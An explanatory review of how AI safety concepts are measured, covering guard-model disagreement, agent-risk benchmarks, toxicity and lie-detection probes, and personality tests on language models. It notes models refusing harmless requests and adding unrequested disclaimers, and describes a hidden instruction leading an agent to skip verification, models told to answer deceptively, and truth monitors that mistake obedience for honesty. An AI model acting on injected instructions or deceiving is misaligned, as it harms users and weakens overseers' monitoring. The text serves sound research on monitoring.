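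Safety classifiers that share category names can still disagree, however. Llama Guard 4 and another guard model, PolyGuard, both use the MLCommons categories. Abdelnasser and colleagues ran both on the same answers from three Arabic language models. The table gives the share of answers that each guard model classified as unsafe.

| Guard model | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
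| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

One guard rated Karnak 1 the least safe model, and the other rated it the safest. Human labels largely resolved the conflict by showing that PolyGuard had caught only 6.7 per cent of the answers people considered unsafe. Without those labels, a reader who saw the same category names in both sets of results would have had little reason to distrust either.

The comparison between varieties of Arabic needs a similar check. A third guard, Qwen3Guard, labelled an average of 21.5 per cent of Karnak's answers unsafe or borderline in Modern Standard Arabic and 26.6 per cent in Lebanese. Karnak may behave worse in Lebanese, or Qwen3Guard may classify Lebanese text differently, in which case measurement invariance fails. Human labels for each variety could distinguish between these explanations.

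### What annotators can mark

A category list limits what annotators can record. When Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues built Aegis 2.0, a dataset for training guard models, they let annotators choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The descriptions yielded nine categories that were missing from the original twelve, including malware, fraud and manipulation. Without that option, annotators would have had to put these cases in the wrong category or label them safe.

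The team argues that the longer list of categories also made its guard better at telling safe from unsafe text. With the same training examples, the longer list raised the average F1 score from 0.787 to 0.803. But when the team added examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, the shorter list scored slightly higher (0.813 against 0.808). The extra categories therefore help more clearly with explaining why the guard blocked something than with deciding what to block.

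When a language model writes the training data, the list of harms also determines which examples exist. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes a guard with 46 written policies and 2,940 subcategories, compared with roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open guards. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmful prompts and matching harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. This is a sensible way to stop a classifier from relying on alarming words, but a harm missing from the list gets neither kind of example.

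The report attributes most of HaloGuard's apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Some of those labels surely are wrong, but if the reviewers applied HaloGuard's definitions, they would also have rejected labels that were correct under the benchmark's definitions.

### When "needs caution" becomes "safe"

Aegis 2.0 also shows how much the boundary between safe and unsafe can affect a dataset's labels. Annotators could mark a conversation as "needs caution" if it was ambiguous or lacked context. The majority label was safe for 10,196 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples, unsafe for 15,012 and "needs caution" for 3,840 (13 per cent). Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues relabelled the "needs caution" examples as "safe" for every experiment in the paper, so 27 per cent of the human-labelled examples that counted as safe had originally been labelled "needs caution".

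The team included the middle label so that each developer could decide how to treat doubtful cases. For example, dark humour may be acceptable in a chatbot for gamers, while a business would want to block it. The team left the stricter version for future work, so its results show only the effect of the permissive choice.

The choice to count "needs caution" as safe or unsafe also affects how the guards score. A strict guard that blocks only the examples marked "unsafe" or "needs caution" would have an F1 score of 1 under the strict labels. Under the permissive labels, the 3,840 "needs caution" examples it blocks would count as false alarms, lowering its precision to 80 per cent (15,012/18,852) and its F1 score to 0.89. A permissive guard that blocks only the "unsafe" examples would also score 0.89 under the strict labels, because it would miss those 3,840 examples. A gap of this size between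 two real guards could therefore reflect a difference in policy rather than ability.

Developers can avoid hiding this by keeping the third label and reporting results with those cases counted as safe and as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a similar label, "controversial", and Abdelnasser and colleagues published both rates for each model. Karnak's rate of unsafe answers was 9.1 per cent when controversial answers counted as safe and 19.8 per cent when they counted as unsafe.

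### Harms that build up over several actions

Guard models for chatbots judge text, but an AI agent can also cause harm by sending messages, moving files or spending money. In an example from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip a verification step and post an unchecked summary to a chat server. The summary might not fall under any of the twelve MLCommons hazards. A monitor that checks only the final message could miss the problem, because the failure happened when the agent skipped the verification step.

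*AgentDoG* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that simple lists of agent risks mix causes with consequences. Such lists put prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the agent reads) next to unauthorised access, which it can cause. The replacement taxonomy classifies risks by 8 sources, 14 kinds of agent failure and 10 kinds of resulting harm. An investigator could record the chat-server case as a hidden instruction, a skipped procedure and the spread of misinformation.

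This is more informative than a single label, but the three questions are harder to separate than the report suggests. It classes unauthorised access as a consequence in the introduction and as a way the agent behaves in a later section. The taxonomy also includes wasteful execution and missed opportunities, so "unsafe" covers some behaviour that would count only as incompetence in other benchmarks.

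Li, Luo and colleagues used the taxonomy to generate 1,000 records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe. The table compares several models that judged whether each record was unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe records it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (general-purpose) | 6.4% | 78.0% |
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen3-4B | 88.9% | 59.2% |
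| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 87.1% | 68.5% |

Llama Guard 3 may have failed partly because its categories don't cover agents. But Qwen3-4B also missed nearly all the unsafe records, even though its prompt was written for judging agents. Long records full of tool calls are probably hard for small models without special training. AgentDoG's training helped it find unsafe records, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 60 per cent of the safe ones.

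Classifying what made a record unsafe was harder than recognising that it was unsafe. GPT-5.4 identified the right source of risk in 33.6 per cent of unsafe records and the right kind of failure in only 13.5 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing among the 14 categories. Some of this difficulty comes from the categories. Human auditors of the benchmark changed only 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but corrected at least one of the finer labels in 129 of the 497 unsafe records. Each record can also have only one label per question, even if two causes contributed.

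The generator selects a source, a failure and a harm from the taxonomy, then writes a record to match. The benchmark can therefore test whether a monitor recognises the listed risks, but it is poorly suited to revealing risks that the taxonomy omits. Records of real incidents, with a free-text option like the one in Aegis 2.0, would be better for finding those.

### Toxicity and the words that signal it

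The term "toxicity" came into AI safety from the moderation of online comments. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for websites, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Because this definition is based on how readers react, the score depends on which readers supply the labels.

Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. Since changing the instructions changed the labels, at least part of the problem was in the human labels before any classifier was trained on them.

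A 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. As with the dermatologists' grades, hiring more annotators with similar views would not remove this bias.

Google has announced that Perspective will close after 2026, but its influence will last longer because other developers have built on its categories. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, for example, drew on them when they wrote the taxonomy for Aegis 2.0.

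Researchers now also look for toxicity inside language models. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect it in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They then broke the model's computation into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the text, and looked for the ones that predicted how confidently the probe classified a prompt.

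A few features explained a substantial part of the probe's confidence, and most of that part came from two features in the model's first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity and appeared in about half of the prompts. The other responds to strong swear words and slurs. The first layer does very little to combine words into a meaning, so the probe seems to rely heavily on vocabulary.

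Palit and colleagues tried to keep their probe from depending on vocabulary by training it on paired sentences. But the pairs come from a dataset for rewriting rude sentences politely while keeping their meaning, so rude wording is the main difference left for a probe to learn. The dependence on vocabulary may therefore come from the training data and not from how the model represents toxicity.

If the probe works as these features suggest, it should give a high score to a moderator's report that quotes an insult or to friends' use of a reclaimed slur, and a low score to a politely worded threat. Developers could test all three cases before using such a probe as a monitor. They should also check whether the information the probe detects affects the model's output. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that mattered only to the probe, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to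 41.3, but the model's next word did not change for any prompt.

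## Human psychological terms applied to language models

Terms such as "extraverted", "anxious" and "dishonest" describe whoever produced a text, whereas "toxic" describes the text itself. Psychologists developed and tested such terms on people, but researchers and developers now use them to explain why a language model answers as it does and to decide how much to trust it.

A kidney equation can work differently for Black and white patients, but both groups have kidney function to measure. In the formula for measurement invariance, G can also separate people from language models, but then one group may not have the trait whose true level is T. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that invariance only makes sense for subjects that have the trait. Giving a model a personality test therefore assumes that it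 has a personality. Even if it does, researchers still need evidence that the test works the same way in models as in people.

### How researchers test a questionnaire

Most of these studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists infer the traits from patterns in people's answers. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic, but neither answer reveals much about whether they are tidy. Factor analysis describes such patterns by treating the answer to each item, i, as a mixture of the five traits:

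$$x_i = \lambda_{i1}W_1 + \dots + \lambda_{i5}W_5 + \varepsilon_i$$

The W's are a respondent's trait levels, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Each λ, called a loading, shows how strongly the item reflects one trait. In a good questionnaire, every item has a large loading on one trait and loadings near zero on the other four. Reverse-worded items, such as "I am introverted" on an extraversion scale, have negative loadings.

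An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. A confirmatory analysis sets the unwanted loadings to zero and checks whether the rest can reproduce the correlations between answers. To compare two groups, researchers require more and more of the equation to match between them. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance adds that the loadings are equal, and scalar invariance adds that respondents with equal trait levels give the same average answers. Without scalar invariance, a difference between the groups' average scores is hard to interpret.

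Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' answers hardly varied without an assigned persona, so the researchers had each model answer as 100 invented people, such as someone who loves to hike. The five traits found in humans did not appear in any of the three models' answers. Reliability coefficients still looked acceptable, at 0.70 to 0.94, but the five-factor statistical model fitted the answers so badly that comparing its loadings with human ones would have been pointless.

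*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human populations often fail these tests too. Sühr and colleagues' own figures partly support this objection. When they fitted one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers scored 0.78 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable, and people's answers scored 0.79. But psychologists had brought the human data close to an acceptable fit by adding narrower sub-traits and a general tendency to agree. With the same additions, the software found no solution for any of the language models.

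### Agreeing with opposite statements

A simpler check is whether a respondent agrees with opposite statements, as the models did when they described themselves as both extroverts and introverts. Sühr and colleagues measured this with another questionnaire, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 4 means strong agreement with every statement. About a million people averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was within the human range but higher than 89 per cent of people's.

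Those models are now obsolete, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a similar problem in 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. They separate a respondent's trait level, θ, from a bias, b, towards high or low answers whatever the item. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answers to forward-worded and reverse-worded items should be

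$$\bar{R}_{\text{forward}} = \theta + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{reverse}} = 6 - \theta + b$$

Suppose a woman averages 4 on neuroticism items like "I worry about things" and 2 on reversed items like "I keep my cool". The equations give her a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item gets a middling trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire had only the forward items, the woman and the model would look equally neurotic.

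Differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the differences between people and 84 per cent of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models.

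These shares describe differences between models, and companies train most assistants to behave in similar ways. If the models' traits barely differ, even a modest bias will account for most of the variation. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models, which were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare these models with the average of all the people, which makes the models look worse but is less fair, because individual people's biases largely cancel out in the average.

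The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Across 29 questionnaire scales and tasks, the models' answers to different items agreed less as the proportion of reverse-worded items rose (correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). The usual reliability coefficient was between 0.85 and 0.96 with few or no reversed items, but agreement between items fell to about zero with a balanced set. The same happened in gambling tasks, where a model that favours option B will appear risk-seeking if B is always the risky choice.

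Nobody has established why some models lean towards agreeing or disagreeing with questionnaire items. Sühr and colleagues suspected that human raters had rewarded models for agreeing, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards disagreeing. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed 50 models' scores on 45 human questionnaires and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation between models. This component was related to how far the models attributed experiences to themselves, which may be part of the cause. A model that denies having feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which Meyer's method would count as bias.

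### Models told whom to imitate

Other researchers report that personality tests work well on language models. Serapio-García and others tested 18 models for *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). They could measure the models' personalities reliably and shape them precisely, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*. An earlier version of the paper, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), explains how they compared test scores with behaviour. They wrote 2,250 prompts, each telling a model to show a trait at one of nine strengths. Under each prompt, the model answered questionnaires and wrote social media posts, and separate software rated the personality in the posts.

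*MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, to test language models. When a prompt strongly pushed large models towards a trait, the matching score rose 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and when it pushed them away, the score fell 95 to 97 per cent of the time. The inventory's built-in checks for inconsistent answers flagged the models whose profiles were untrustworthy.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had newer models imitate specific real people, based on information such as their demographics and their answers in other experiments. The items usually grouped into the same five traits as in people, though sometimes only after the researchers dropped one or more items. This improves on the 2023 models' results but shows only configural invariance. Some of the structure may also come from the information about the real people, whose traits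 were already related in this way.

All three studies show that a questionnaire can detect which character a model has been told to play, but not that a model has a personality when nobody assigns it one, because the same prompt shapes both the test answers and the posts. Detecting an assigned character is useful for designing a tutor or simulating a survey. Meyer and colleagues tested models without assigned characters, so their results are compatible with those of the three studies.

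### What models report and what they do

A score could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and four tasks testing risk-taking, implicit bias, yielding to social pressure and adjusting stated confidence. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were statistically significant, fewer than chance would produce on average. Only one was in the expected direction. But this is a hard test, because even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour.

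The researchers then asked the models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The models' correlation averaged 0.40 on three of the tasks when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for social pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Much of the original agreement probably arose because the models could see the questions and their own answers while doing the task.

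The confidence task was an exception, as its correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. On the implicit bias task, the correlation was strongly negative in both settings. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers tended to be more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues note that people sometimes show the same reversal, but a developer who relied on the stated intention would wrongly expect less stereotyped answers.

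*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the problem is human trait words or whether models are poor at describing themselves in any words. Contreras wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models formed five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93. Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' answers to ordinary requests on the same five factors.

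The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, the quality people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models. Better vocabulary therefore did not solve the problem, much of which probably comes from asking models about themselves.

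### What counts as a lie

Researchers can detect lies without relying on a model's self-reports by training a probe on its internal activations, but they still have to decide what a lie is. A common definition, from the philosopher Don Fallis, is that someone lies by stating what they believe to be false. Applying this to a model requires an account of what the model believes, but the same model can play both a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax.

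von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, treat a model's belief as whatever its default assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They asked the assistant each question five times and discarded questions on which it disagreed with the facts. Three models then answered the remaining 1,486 questions both as the assistant and as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, for a total of 8,916 responses. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's belief, even when it fits the persona.

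The researchers tested eight existing probes by how well they ranked true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. On Llama 3.3 70B, most scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, several probes did much worse. They then built three tests in which the true answer lacks something that usually accompanies truth:

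- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to produce a false answer than a true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- Instruction compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

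The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B from five of the earlier probes and the researchers' own.

| What the probe learned from | Both answers under persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
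| Stories in which a character may have a reason to deceive | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| von Klinski's training data | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test on this model. A compliance score of 0.03 means the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. This is construct-irrelevant variance, because the score depends on obedience when it should depend only on truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that truth and obedience became linked because companies train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer is usually a disobedient one. The probes' original tests could not reveal the mistake as long as truth and obedience occurred together.

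Their own probe was trained on simple facts, including some questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so they acknowledge that its success on tests that set truth against obedience is unsurprising. The persona results are better evidence because the probe scored at least 0.90 on all three models without any personas in its training. Even so, three tests cannot rule out every confusion. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed a persona prompt, so it must have responded to some other property.

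The definition is open to dispute too. A human actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, because nobody expects the lines to be the actor's own opinions. von Klinski and colleagues count the equivalent answer from a model as a lie, because it can mislead users whatever the model's reason for giving it. That definition suits a monitor meant to protect users from false information, but not one meant to detect intentional deception, which would then flag requested fiction as well. Under a different definition, a probe could be excused for failing the persona-belief test, since it may be detecting what the character believes. The compliance failures are harder to excuse, because the correct answer to 7 + 6 doesn't depend on how lying is defined.

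Lying may not be a single property inside a model. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four kinds of lie, including claiming to be human and denying knowledge of a hazardous task. A standard linear probe averaged 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained separately on each kind averaged 0.93, so the model's activations differ between lies and honest answers of each kind. But these probes may have relied on clues specific to each dataset, so their success doesn't show that they detected lying.

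### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

Even a probe that correctly detects truth may not reveal what drives a model's answers, just as some features that the toxicity probe relied on had no effect on the model's next word. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They then broke its activations into 16,384 features and ranked these by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

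The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer changed.

| Removed from the activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.7% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 features ranked highly in both ways | 12.1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The direction the probe reads affects the model's answers, but the features most aligned with it contribute relatively little. Tiwari and colleagues also found that removing features ranked highly for both alignment and contribution did not make the model more honest. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Those features may therefore be more related to answering "True" than to honesty. The study covers one model and one task, so other truth probes may behave differently.

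A signal that reliably warns of a problem is useful for monitoring even if it has no effect on the model's behaviour. But developers who want to use the signal to explain an answer, or to make a model more honest by changing its activations, need evidence from interventions that it affects behaviour.

### A faulty measure or the wrong subject

Some human measures are doubtful even when applied to people. The Myers–Briggs test sorts people into 16 types by splitting each of four continuous scores in two, so someone who scores near a cutoff can easily get a different type on another day. Myers–Briggs types assigned to models have the same fault. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* raises a separate objection, that models lack stable dispositions and show at most "personality expression", meaning statistical regularities in what they write.

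Big Five questionnaires work reasonably well in people, so most of their problems with language models are new. Lin compares giving them to models to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where it gives the same maximum reading every time and reveals little about the water's temperature. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives an example from ability testing. Psychologists use factor analysis to find general mental abilities behind people's test scores. Applied to language models' benchmark results, the same method tends to produce a main factor that mostly reflects the number of parameters, which has no counterpart in people.

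Questionnaires with few reverse-worded items cannot separate a trait from a habit of agreeing, in people or in models. The habit accounts for only a small part of the differences between people but most of the differences between models, so a flaw that psychologists could tolerate becomes serious. Researchers can fix it by balancing regular and reverse-worded items, but that alone would not show that a model has the trait. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that when invariance fails, the test may be flawed, or personality may work differently in models, if they have personalities at all.

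### When a familiar word is justified

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, defend human questionnaires as diagnostic tools for models. They argue that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the human writing they are trained on, and that these traits can influence their behavior. On this view, a developer does not need to decide whether a model is really cautious if calling it cautious helps to predict its answers.

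This is a good argument for keeping the words, but it supports the questionnaires less well. The people in Contreras's study agreed enough about guardedness to tell models apart, so the word can describe a real difference in behaviour. The models' own answers could not replace those ratings, and AI judges may not be a safe substitute for human raters either. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges might wrongly conclude that it worked.

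To justify using a psychological term to describe a model's behaviour, developers should show that people agree on when the term applies, and that it predicts what the model does in new conversations and on new tasks. They also need tests like von Klinski's, which separate the named quality from others that usually accompany it. Lin argues that stronger claims need stronger evidence. Someone who says that a model is anxious, and not just that it writes anxious sentences, should show that something inside it does what anxiety does in people, such as detecting threats and changing how the model responds to them. A developer who wants to know only whether a model admits its mistakes can test that directly, without showing that the model is honest.

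## Choosing, testing and replacing a concept vocabulary

When a term such as "honest" fits a model poorly, developers can keep the term and test it better, or redefine it more narrowly, as when "risk" becomes "expected spending next year". They can also have an algorithm search for concepts in the data or in a model's activations, or coin a new word for something that no existing term describes. The faults of human measures can return even with discovered concepts and new words, because people still have to work out what these mean.

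### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to understand AI systems. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so machines have some concepts that humans lack. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it. Even a concept that looks familiar may differ from ours. In 2017 OpenAI found a network unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied.

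They answer several objections. One is that machine concepts will converge with ours as models improve. They reply that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to move further away from our concepts. Another is that researchers should map a network's workings exactly instead of naming abstractions. They reply that biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.

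The most serious objection to coining new words is that ordinary language can already describe any new concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but say the descriptions would be too long to reuse and combine. Someone without the word "house" could describe one, but would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to coin words, but existing vocabulary may still be merely inconvenient. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the opposing conjecture that AI systems have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behaviour and impossible to translate into human terms. It offers no argument for this, so the question remains open.

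### Teaching a model a new word

To show that the idea can work, Hewitt and colleagues added words to Gemma, a Google language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They froze the rest of the model and adjusted only the new word's embedding, E_w:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\,[L(x, y_c, y_r)]$$

Here x is a prompt containing the new word, y_c is an answer that shows the desired quality and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss, L, falls as the model learns to favour y_c over y_r. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

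The first word meant keeping to a requested length. None of Gemma's answers met the test's length limits without the word, but many did with it. The second word meant variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number even after 100 guesses. Random guessing reaches 69 per cent after 10. The second word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

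People already have words for length and variety, so these results show better control of a model but no new understanding. To try to learn something from Gemma, the researchers trained the third word on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. Requests for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", produced effusive writing, and requests for the opposite produced refusals. But Gemma scored the two kinds of answer similarly, averaging 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

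In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words and asked it what each one meant. They then replaced the new word in a prompt with the model's explanation and checked whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words moved the model's answers 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples, and English descriptions based on its explanations moved them 83 per cent of the way. For most of these concepts, ordinary English worked nearly as well as a new word.

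Single-word synonyms were less effective and sometimes odd. After Gemma learned a word for one-sentence answers, it gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

This check shows that an explanation has the intended effect, but not that it is accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers included giving random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences. Prompting the model with it produced even more wrongness than the training examples did (127 per cent), but would also have produced much besides wrong answers. Some synonyms may come from the training setup. The researchers initialised the embedding for "uses the word *like* often" with the embedding of the word "single", and Gemma's synonyms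 for it included "solitary", "lone" and "single". None of these synonyms made Gemma use "like" much more.

The strongest evidence for new words comes from a concept with no everyday name: answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with a new word and 28 per cent of the time when given five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better than a new word (92 per cent against 74). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes another use for new words. Developers teach a model a word for an unwanted trait, use that word as the whole system prompt during further training, and delete the word before release. The aim is to tie the trait to a word that is unavailable to users.

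### New chess concepts for grandmasters

If machines have useful concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program also has many human chess concepts, which probes could read from its activations.

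Schut and colleagues looked for plans that AlphaZero preferred. For a given position, they compared the line of play it chose with a worse line it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same depth, t, in the two lines, they searched for a vector v that satisfied

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

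Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v keeps most entries at zero. The resulting vector represents something that the better line has more of at every step.

The researchers kept a concept vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves could learn the concept from examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors because patterns from human games could represent them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

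Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

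Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this gain a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with that mix of gains and losses the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The improvement is probably still statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

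It is also unclear what the players learned. "Solved" means choosing AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the AI student by teaching it random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. A group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have provided the same check.

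In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. Chess players have words for each part of this plan, but the grandmasters found the combination unnatural, and the researchers found its common idea hard to name without oversimplifying. The study therefore suggests that people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept from examples, without a new word for it.

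### How human terms return through labels

Researchers have several ways to discover concepts without a list. Many of them approximate a network's activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each d_k is a direction that may correspond to a concept, z_k is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant that some methods omit. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations while keeping most of the z_k at zero for any one input. Researchers usually call the directions features.

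Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, used a related method that requires the weights and directions to be non-negative. They built a bottleneck from 3,000 discovered concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It used an average of only 21 concepts per image and classified 79.0 per cent of images correctly, compared with 80.9 per cent for the original network. For bird species, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 76.7 to 74.6 per cent, but the bottleneck used 81 of its 200 concepts per image.

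The algorithm numbers these concepts instead of naming them. Concept 1985 responded less when the researchers erased the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, so "saw blade" is a reasonable label, though "metal edge" might fit equally well. The choice between them matters when the concept responds to something else.

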